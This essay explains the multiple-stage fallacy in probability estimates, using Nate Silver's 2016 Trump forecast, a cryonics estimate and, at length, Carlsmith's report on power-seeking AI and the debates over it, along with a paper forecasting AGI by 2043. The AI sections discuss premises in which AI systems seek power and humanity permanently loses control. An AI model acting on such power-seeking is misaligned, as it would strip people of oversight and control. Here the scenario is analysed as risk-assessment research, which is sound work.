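# The multiple-stage fallacy and disputes over conjunctive AI risk estimates

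## Nate Silver's forecast for Trump and the error Yudkowsky named

In the multiple-stage fallacy, a forecaster lists the stages an outcome must pass through, guesses a probability for each, and multiplies them to get a probability that is too low. This can happen when the forecaster ignores what success at earlier stages would reveal about later ones, keeps the guesses too close to 50%, or includes stages the outcome doesn't require. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and errors of reasoning, named the fallacy in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a March 2016 Facebook post prompted by a case from American politics. Critics have since applied the term to several estimates about AI, especially the one in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI.

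In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", described six stages Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki page that followed Yudkowsky's post, lists them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". They run chronologically, from the crowded early field through the first two contests to the party convention.

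In a passage reprinted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom*, Silver explained that the 2% figure came from giving Trump "a 50 percent chance of surviving each subsequent stage of the gantlet". Six stages at 50% each give 1/64, or about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%. For the last stage, Silver relied on the political science theory known as "The Party Decides", which holds that parties want reliable, electable nominees. Trump looked bad on both counts, so Silver expected Republican leaders to go to great lengths to stop him even if he got that far.

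### When multiplying is correct

There is nothing wrong with multiplication as such. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the chance of B on the assumption that A is true. For any three events the chain rule of probability theory states that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and the pattern continues for as many events as one likes. This is a theorem. It holds whether or not the events have anything to do with one another, so long as each factor after the first is conditional on everything before it. A forecaster can safely leave the conditions out only when the events are independent, meaning that news of some of them does not change the odds of the rest.

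An invented example shows how much the conditions can matter. A candidate faces six stages, and there are two equally likely possibilities. Either voters like the candidate far more than anyone realises, and each stage has a 90% chance of going well, or the support is weak, and each stage has a 10% chance. Before the first stage, the chance of passing any single stage is 50%, the average of the two. Multiplying six of those together gives 1.6%, as in Silver's article. The true chance of passing all six is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, which is 26.6%, about seventeen times as high.

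The gap arises because each pass is evidence that the electorate is friendly. A friendly electorate is nine times as likely as a hostile one to produce a pass at the first stage, so a single pass raises the chance that the electorate is friendly from 50% to 90%. The chance of passing the second stage is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two passes, the electorate is almost certainly friendly.

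| Stage | Chance of passing, given that all earlier stages went well | True chance of getting this far | Result of multiplying 50% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 90% | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 90% | 26.6% | 1.6% |

The hidden fact about the voters is a common factor: it makes all the stages likely together or unlikely together. Someone who watched the candidate pass four stages and still multiplied 50% by 50% for the remaining two would say 25%, when the right answer is 81%. (The mistake can also run the other way. If winning the early contests used up the money for the later ones, each success would lower the odds of the next, and the naive product would be too high.)

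### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky thought Silver had overlooked what early successes would reveal. He suspected that Silver, when estimating Trump's chance of accumulating delegates between March and June, had pictured the Trump of August 2015 instead of a Trump who had already been winning for months, in a world where that sort of thing happens. If so, Silver had put unconditional probabilities into a formula that requires conditional ones.

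Silver's wording leaves room for a defence, because a chance of "surviving each subsequent stage" sounds like the chance for a candidate who has survived the earlier ones. That is a conditional probability, and on that reading the formula is correct and only the values are in question. Yudkowsky's second point, which applies even on this reading, is that forecasters who know the chain rule still find it hard to update far enough on a success they have only imagined. Seeing Trump win four stages would change their view of the electorate much more than supposing that he had.

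Silver's later numbers fit the second point fairly well. In December 2015, he added a note to the August article saying that the most difficult hurdles were still to come, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*. Yet in early January he gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance, as Morris (2016) reported in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. Iowa had not voted, so at most two of the six stages were over, and a 50% chance at each of the other four gives about 6%. After watching Trump last through the autumn, Silver rated his remaining chances at least twice as high as the August figures implied. Some of the increase may reflect other news, such as the polls, but one would expect an increase if the August guesses had not taken Trump's hypothetical survival seriously enough.

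The next item on Yudkowsky's list is disjunctive routes, meaning ways to reach the outcome without going through every listed stage. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the chance of the outcome only if every stage is required. Otherwise, the product is the chance of one path and leaves out the others.

People also tend to give middling guesses. If an outcome with a true probability of 90% is split into ten equally difficult stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 99%. A cautious person who never goes above 90% will end up at 35% at most, and adding stages lowers the figure further. Yudkowsky thought the danger was greatest for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, because they have learned to distrust the high numbers that a long list requires. Asking the audience to supply the probabilities doesn't help, since whoever wrote the list has already decided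 how many factors there will be. He added that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to think of more stages.

An older name for the fallacy gives a clue to who he thought was committing it. Yudkowsky used to call it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy, in the definition of Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, is judging the probability of "A and B" to be greater than that of A or of B alone, which can never be right. The standard example describes a woman named Linda in a way that suggests an activist, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second. Yudkowsky had warned readers about this error himself, in *Burdensome Details* (2007). What he objected to in 2016 was the warning turned into a trick. Somebody takes an arbitrary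 event, breaks it into apparent stages, and invokes the conjunction fallacy to make the event look hopeless. (The old phrase had also headed a mailing-list quarrel in which Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, defended the usual reading of the Linda experiment. That was a different matter, and a reader of the post thought the name a poor one anyway.)

Yudkowsky tested Silver's method against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as elections. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. A 50% chance for each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while the market price implied 74%. Yudkowsky suggested that this price corresponded to something like 90% for gathering enough delegates and then 80% for winning the convention. He remarked how overconfident those two figures would have sounded from anyone who couldn't cite a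 market.

The comparison is good but imperfect. A conditional probability given in August has to average over all the ways Trump might have got through four stages, including narrowly, while the March market price reflected the one way he actually had, with the votes counted and many rivals gone. An August forecaster could therefore reasonably have said less than 74%, but it is much harder to see how that average could be as low as 25%.

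Replacing Silver's combined 25% for the last two stages with 74%, while keeping 50% for each of the first four, raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%, which is still very low. Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting probability "might not have been crazy", but he objected to the specific logic that produced it.

The two versions of the argument treat disjunctive routes differently. In the original post, Yudkowsky wrote that neglected alternatives did not seem to have played a critical role in Silver's forecast, though he had often seen them matter elsewhere. On Arbital, the Trump case is also an example of this error, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight of the sixth never took place. Whether this counts as skipping the sixth stage or passing it with a conditional probability near 1, removing its factor of one half doubles Silver's product to 3.1%.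 The Arbital page also swaps the guesses for the last two stages, to 80% for the delegates and 90% for the convention. Yudkowsky's verdict is harsher there, and he calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

### What Trump's win could prove

Silver published his own post-mortem in May 2016, titled "How I Acted Like A Pundit And Screwed Up On Donald Trump". "We didn't just get unlucky", he wrote, as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. His main explanation was that the early forecasts were "subjective odds" that he and his colleagues had turned into percentages, rather than the output of a statistical model. Morris noted that the percentages made the odds look more precise than they were. The present system of choosing nominees dates only from 1972, so there was little history to build a model on, and too little to justify so low a number.

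*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread, opens with Silver's view that giving Trump a 2% or 5% chance was too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". The comments on Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, give the reasoning behind roughly 10 to 12%. Silver had found six or eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, and all of them had lost, so the raw frequency would put Trump's chance at zero. If one instead starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, the estimate after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% for six candidates and 10% for eight.

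None of the five headings in Silver's post-mortem concerns multiplying stages, but his diagnosis is compatible with Yudkowsky's. For six equal stages to produce a 10% chance, each needs a conditional probability of about 68%, and for 15%, each needs about 73%. Nobody in August 2015 could have distinguished a 50% stage from a 70% stage with any confidence, yet using 70% instead of 50% for every stage changes the result by a factor of more than seven. Any six-stage product therefore seems fragile, regardless of the forecaster's skill.

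Sam Wang, a rival forecaster at the Princeton Election Consortium, criticized Silver's revised figure. He wrote that it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and he doubted that Silver would have published any revision if Trump had lost. One of his commenters pointed out that a different starting assumption, such as a one-in-sixteen chance for each of sixteen candidates, could have produced something close to the original estimate. Wang thought the polls had long pointed to Trump and that Silver should have heeded them.

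Trump's nomination cannot by itself refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, but it is evidence against it. His win was five times as likely on a forecast of 10% as on one of 2%, so it should moderately shift belief towards the forecaster who said 10%. Checking whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the things they call 2% happen about 2% of the time, takes many forecasts. Business Insider reported that Silver made this point in his own defence and then conceded that the early forecasts had been overconfident anyway.

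Before the 2012 election, Silver had scolded experts for writing off Herman Cain, another outsider seeking the Republican nomination. Cain dropped out a month later. According to Business Insider, Silver told his readers that he had "over-learned" the lesson from Cain by the time Trump ran, and he warned that pundits might now overrate the next candidate like Trump.

Yudkowsky's comparison of 25% with 74% is better evidence than the final result, because it isolates the last two stages and compares one probability with another. But it covers only one campaign, so we can learn little from it about how often people go wrong when they multiply stages.

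### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky gave a blog post by Jeff Kaufman as a worse example, calling it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) was deciding whether to sign up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future technology will revive them. It would cost him about $300 a year, and he valued certain revival at about $10,000 a year, so he needed the chance of revival to be at least 1 in 33. He then listed some thirty things that could go wrong, in three main groups covering getting frozen, staying frozen and being revived. They ranged from botched paperwork to nuclear war to a future in which nobody cares to run his mind on a computer.

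Yudkowsky said the post used unconditional probabilities and ignored disjunctive routes, both "at great length", and invited middling guesses. The first accusation is wrong, because Kaufman had explained in a footnote that each guess was conditional on none of the earlier failures having happened. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed the footnote.

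Kaufman also agreed that it is hard to imagine a run of successes properly, and he called this a real reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he had tried to do it. He gave a low chance to computing being too expensive to run his mind, for example, because a world that could read a frozen brain would surely have cheap computers. He had left out disjunctive routes on purpose. The obvious one was to revive the body itself instead of scanning the brain, and he put that below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He also objected to the hint that he was a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had fixed his threshold before he did the sums.

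He partly conceded the objection about middling guesses. The many catch-all "other" items in his first version added up to a 75% chance of failure. He had since corrected this in a second version, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, where he and five other people each gave conditional probabilities for the same 24 questions. Yudkowsky dismissed that one too, in a comment, as a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He said he could make cryonics sound almost certain by lumping the failures together and listing the ways to succeed one by one. Another commenter calculated that people who refuse to go above 99% for any step will give at most a 37% chance to a process with a hundred steps.

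The six answers are the most useful part of the exchange because they show that a long list of steps does not force a low estimate. The estimated chances of success ranged from 1 in 1,500, which was Kaufman's own, to 65%. The person who reached 65% gave the 24 steps an average chance of about 98% each. Kaufman's pessimism came largely from a single step. After reading a neuroscientist's comment to that effect, he thought it 95% likely that present methods fail to preserve what matters in the brain. That figure is debatable, but it is far from a middling guess. Without that step, his estimate would be about 1 in 75.

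A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a better case against Kaufman than Yudkowsky had. Kaufman's original figures implied only about a 3% chance of getting frozen and staying frozen without mishap. Such a surprising outcome would usually have an explanation, perhaps that cryonics had become large and successful. Revival technology would then be more likely too, and nearly all the later chances of failure should drop. It is hard to account for every such possibility across thirty conditional guesses, and the commenter doubted that Kaufman had managed it. Even if a footnote establishes that the author meant the numbers to be conditional, he may not have adjusted them enough.

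Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at which people get through each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the overall share directly. He thought two examples of failure, one of which he disputed, were too little evidence to declare a fallacy, and he asked for more examples, both good and bad.

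Several readers of Yudkowsky's post disliked the name. One asked whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages or making the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list. The post supports both readings, since it names specific errors that a careful person might avoid but also advises against this style of reasoning altogether. The same reader said that Yudkowsky had at least pointed to particular mistakes in Silver's case, but in Kaufman's seemed to treat the mere presence of many stages as an excuse not to argue the point. Another complained that the label lets people imply that any multi-stage estimate is fallacious without finding the error. A third passed on a remark from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, that the top forecasters there had used the method "all the time".

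## Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe, its critics and his replies

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies six probabilities to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, wanted numbers that people could disagree with one at a time. Critics associate this AI estimate with the multiple-stage fallacy more than any other, but Carlsmith knew about the fallacy before he published and cited both Yudkowsky and Kaufman on it.

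The report estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion (advanced capability), make and carry out plans (agentic planning), and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans (strategic awareness). He calls these APS systems.

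| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
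| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. The two 40% figures lower it the most. On the third premise, he expected perfect safety to be very hard to achieve, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build systems that behave well in the situations they actually meet, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many of the bad ones. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the end of human control, and that people might react in time.

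Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six original numbers in place, so readers can't tell which premises he now thought more likely. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described himself as "substantially more worried" than the typical person at the AI company Anthropic about misalignment, the problem of AI systems with aims their makers did not intend. That is consistent with the upward revision, though it compares him with his new colleagues and doesn't give a probability.

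### The report's own precautions

Carlsmith warned readers of the same three dangers that Yudkowsky had listed: updating too little on the earlier premises, being reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and overlooking routes to catastrophe that don't require every premise to be true.

He agreed that the third applied to him and called his figure a lower bound. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

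For the other two problems, he wrote an appendix with a three-premise version. It gives 65% for APS systems being feasible, 35% for safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% for the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, or about 5% again. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith had deliberately made the two sets of numbers consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises. (Strictly, the short version should have come out slightly higher than the long one, since it doesn't require strong incentives. It came out slightly lower, but nobody should read much into half a percentage point here.)

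He also warned that a short list can hide how many separate things have to happen. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and finding a bias in one method does not show that another is better.

The appendix also recasts the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. It gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, a 20% chance that the incentives will be weak if they are feasible, and so on, for a total of 95%. But each of the six numbers is 100% minus the original, so the total had to be 95%.

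### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was far higher. He published his criticisms, interspersed with Carlsmith's replies, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

After disputing several of the premises, Soares turned to the method. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give each one about 50%, so the product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and Soares worried that the probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

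The coincidence is only weak evidence that Carlsmith committed the fallacy, because his six probabilities range from 40% to 95% and his three-premise version gives a result well below the 12.5% that the formula predicts. But that result doesn't show that he avoided the fallacy either, because he had matched the three-premise version to the six-premise one.

Carlsmith replied that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", which a good formulation should capture. For example, if someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Where a common factor links the stages, he thought the argument should state it as a separate premise. In Trump's case, this could be that he was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also thought an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least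 about three premises: AI has to arrive, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims we intend) has to be a real problem, and we have to fail at it and die.

Soares accepted that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. But he said it takes considerable skill to push conditional probabilities far enough towards the extremes, and he saw no sign of that skill in Carlsmith's numbers.

His reason for wanting extreme numbers is close to Yudkowsky's point about Trump. The future usually surprises us, so if the first one or two stages on somebody's list happen as predicted, the thinking behind the list was probably at least partly right, and we should be much more confident about the remaining stages. Eventually the later probabilities should be so close to certainty that splitting them into further steps hardly lowers the total.

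Carlsmith agreed, and he looked for common factors that might play such a role. He suggested very fast AI progress, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about AI. But he did not see why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He thought any link would mostly come from what we learn about whose views to trust. That kind of link is enough to affect a forecast, just as a candidate's early win changes expectations about later contests by revealing that voters already like the candidate. The size of the effect depends on how much an early premise reveals about a later one, and two premises about different subjects may reveal little about each other.

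Soares argued that very few AI systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the fifth premise should be very likely if the fourth is true. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising his estimate for the fifth premise for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 80% to reflect this correlation would double his total to about 10%, regardless of whether long lists of premises are misleading in general.

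Soares next dismissed the reversed version of the argument, which is disjunctive because any one of the six items is enough for survival. Guessing 50% for each item raises the chance of survival to 63 in 64, so this version has the same bias as the original. Carlsmith replied that he had included it to address a different problem, that some people think scepticism is a virtue and give a low probability to any claim they are shown.

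Soares wanted a conjunctive account of survival. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that equally modest guesses can produce a high or a low risk, depending on whether the long list of conditions is for survival or for catastrophe.

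Carlsmith found this helpful but didn't think survival strictly required all three conditions. Humanity might have fewer than 20 years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve the problem because it turned out to be easy. If humanity still had, say, a 30% chance of survival when one or more of the conditions failed, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46% (22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%).

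Both lists therefore leave out disjunctive routes, but Carlsmith had a better case that his omissions were small. Almost any AI takeover scenario includes enormous damage and a loss of human control, so the last three premises are hard to skip. He thought routes around the other premises accounted for well under half of the total risk. Even if they accounted for half, his 5% estimate would only rise to 10%.

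Soares also gave his own probabilities for the three-premise version, 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that he would get a lower answer with six premises, and he did. His probabilities were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that the fallacy affected him too, and said his real estimate was higher than either figure.

This is one person guessing quickly, but it shows that finer steps can lower an estimate. Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's estimate by only eight percentage points, whereas he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart on the same three premises. Soares could say that Carlsmith's conditional probabilities were too timid, but he would then have to argue about those particular probabilities. Carlsmith explained the gap by saying that he took more optimistic possibilities seriously, about the difficulty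 of alignment, the speed of progress and the competence of society, and that these added up.

### Reviewers who used the same premises

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made a simpler complaint in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post in which Carlsmith announced the report. A 5% chance of catastrophe means a 95% chance of no catastrophe, which seemed very confident to Bensinger. The world looked to him like one headed for catastrophe. If he was right, months of careful study shouldn't leave someone 94% sure of the opposite, and he suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy explained Carlsmith's low estimate.

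Bensinger raised the counterargument himself. If an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, you should confidently expect not to draw a magenta one, even if you are about to draw one. Carlsmith similarly answered that if a man has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, we should doubt his next one, even if it turns out to be right. I think this answer succeeds, because Bensinger needed to show that the evidence supported a higher number, and he could not do that by showing that a low number would be wrong in the world he expected.

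Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates for some or all of Carlsmith's argument. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), with a median of about 3%. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

The table groups the premises for Carlsmith and four of the reviewers: Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected APS systems by around 2030.

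| | Premises 1–2 together | Premises 3–6 together | Product of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 15% | 0.00015% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 24% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 52% | 9.9% | 5% |
| Lifland | 58.5% | 51% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 69% | 63% | 44% |

As with Kaufman's cryonics questions, people using the same list of steps reached very different answers, so the list alone can't have determined them. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after people are able and eager to build APS systems. Carlsmith had predicted something like this, since he doubted that many of his critics would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them.

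But the list could still have lowered everyone's answer somewhat. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiple stages, gave an overall estimate of 65%, well above the 44% that his six numbers imply.

Lifland thought the framing made people underestimate the risk. Carlsmith's premises lead the reader to ask whether some particular AI system will take over. Lifland preferred to ask how humanity could reach a stable position where nobody deploys a system that takes over. He thought this might be very hard with many companies and governments involved, and that probabilities above 90% for some premises might be justified even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a position mattered, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted this in part, but said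 one could still ask which positions would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

Gregory Lewis, another participant in the forum discussion, pointed out that people can err in the other direction. He said better forecasters often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance that a suggestive event will lead to something dramatic. Listing several fairly plausible paths to disaster could also make disaster seem too likely.

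### The argument over the 80% premise

Several years later, Yudkowsky derided the 5% estimate in Carlsmith's report as a multiple-stage fallacy that gave "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". He made the comment in a discussion of *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, an essay on the benefits of seeking modest changes at AI companies.

Another commenter replied that this was false. The second premise requires strong incentives, which is a stronger condition than somebody trying, and APS systems are a much narrower category than agentic AI. The commenter would have put the premise at about 90%, because some other kind of AI might be more competitive by the time APS systems were feasible. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. But the commenter agreed with him that the report committed the fallacy, because an AI takeover could easily happen without strong incentives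 to build APS systems.

A third participant thought even 90% was absurdly low and offered to bet, suggesting that spending of $1 billion a year would be a reasonable test of "strong incentives". By that definition the premise looks close to certain. But Carlsmith was doubtful because he thought collections of specialised systems might do most of the work that seemed to require an APS system.

The argument also matters less than its tone suggests. Raising the probability of the second premise from 80% to 100% increases Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%. If the estimate was far too low, most of the error must be in other premises, and the two 40% figures are the natural ones to check.

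### If the first two premises hold

Yudkowsky tested Silver's method by looking only at the stages that Trump had yet to pass. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass them all, while the betting market implied 74%. We can try a similar test on Carlsmith's premises. The AI agents of 2026 plan and carry out long tasks, and companies are competing hard to build better ones. One could dispute whether these agents meet every part of the APS definition, but suppose that the first two premises hold. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four then gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

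The truth of the first two premises shouldn't by itself change those four numbers, because Carlsmith already made them conditional on those premises. But the date might, because the numbers have to average over every way that APS systems might arrive by 2070, and an arrival in the 2020s is one of the earliest. When he explained the 40% for his third premise, he remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems want. If the systems come after five years, much of that progress won't have happened, so the 40% should probably go up. The underlying difficulty of alignment may not depend on the date, as he told Soares, but how much of the problem people have solved by then surely does. Soares said he would be much more hopeful if this kind of AI came after 2070.

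Early arrival is also a reason to put more trust in the people who expected it, including Soares and Kokotajlo, who were pessimistic about the later premises too. I give this less weight, because someone who correctly predicts when AI will arrive can still be wrong about how it will behave.

There is also a reason to lower the numbers. Carlsmith expected safety work to become steadily more useful as researchers spent years finding and fixing problems in real systems. If that is happening, the third and fifth premises could both be less likely than he thought. Raising both from 40% to 60% gives a total of 22%, while lowering both to 25% gives 4%.

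Yudkowsky could compare Silver's figure with a market price. No comparable price exists for the loss of human control, partly because people who bet on it and won would have trouble collecting their money. The nearest substitute is the reviewers' combined estimates for the last four premises, which range from almost zero to about 81%, the product of Soares's last four numbers.

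## Three later disputes over multiplied AI forecasts

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that year. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges put the chance between 10% and 45%.

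The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative" AGI because the definition is so demanding. On their reading, self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not meet it.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed | Running product |
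|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% | 0.67% |
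| 8. Wars don't | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The third step lowers the product most, and the authors calculated its 16% probability. They thought AGI would probably need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000. They also thought 2023 computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years.

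Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They therefore checked their own for two of the errors on Yudkowsky's list, using unconditional probabilities and neglecting disjunctive routes, and concluded that they had made neither. In conditioning their estimates, for example, they had assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than ours does. Conditioning also made some of their estimates more pessimistic. They expected AGI to increase the risk of war, because a country about to lose its markets and its military standing might attack.

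### The 62% chance of derailment

One commenter called the paper a central example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The commenter had only skimmed it, but still tried to find the specific places where the conditioning went wrong.

The most specific criticism was that the paper overstated the chance of derailment by events such as a war or a depression. By the paper's numbers, the first five steps have only about a 1% chance of all happening before 2043. If they do, they probably finish just before the deadline, which leaves little time for such events to interfere. Yet the last five probabilities multiply to 38%, which implies a 62% chance of derailment.

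One of the authors replied that derailments don't come after the first five steps, because transformative AGI already exists once those have happened. The 62% is the chance that something diverts the world from a path that would otherwise have led to transformative AGI, so a pandemic in 2025 could count. This is a legitimate way to split up the forecast, although it isn't what "conditional on prior steps" normally means. The commenter objected that the paper often assumed AGI already existed when it discussed derailments. The author answered that expensive AGI would come well before transformative AGI, giving governments and rivals time to react to it.

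The paper's 30% risk of derailment by war was based largely on the possibility that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's AI chips. One criticism was that a world that has massively expanded chip production, or is about to, would probably depend much less on Taiwan. The author called this "a great criticism" and said the estimate might be too anchored to where factories are today.

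The critic therefore showed a conditioning error, but a small one. Removing the risk of war raises the forecast from 0.4% to 0.57%, and removing all five derailments raises it to 1.1%.

The same commenter made the more damaging point that the paper left out disjunctive routes to AGI. It included shocks that could push the world off the path to AGI, but none that could push it back onto that path. The commenter suggested an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track raises the total to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it to about 3%. The author replied that they hadn't explicitly allocated probability to such scenarios and that it was "very reasonable to do so".

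These percentages were only illustrations. The commenter acknowledged that speeding up a world decades behind schedule is harder than delaying one barely on schedule. There may also be some double counting, because the authors had considered whether AI would speed up chip progress when they estimated the earlier steps. But an estimate of 0.4% is very sensitive to omissions, because adding any neglected route with a 1% chance more than triples it.

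Another commenter thought the argument was too conjunctive, and compared it to adding up five quantities that are each equally likely to be above or below average. All five will be above average only one time in 32, but the total will be above average half the time, because high values can make up for low ones. In the same way, very efficient software could make up for mediocre chips. The commenter acknowledged that the authors allow for this within the third step.

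They have more trouble with the second step. Humans learn most physical skills within ten years, so an AGI that learned no faster could still be ready by 2043 if it arrived early, and thousands of copies could practise in parallel. One author replied that real-world practice would be a bottleneck, as it has been for self-driving cars. The author agreed that the step would be no obstacle if AGI existed today, but said it would become one if AGI arrived in, say, 2038. In saying so, the author came close to admitting that the second step is required only in some cases. Dropping it raises the total probability to 1%.

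The first commenter made the broadest objection, that the first five steps are all aspects of one trend. That trend would be a common factor, as in the Trump example. The commenter did not offer a better list or new numbers.

### What 2026 can say about 2043

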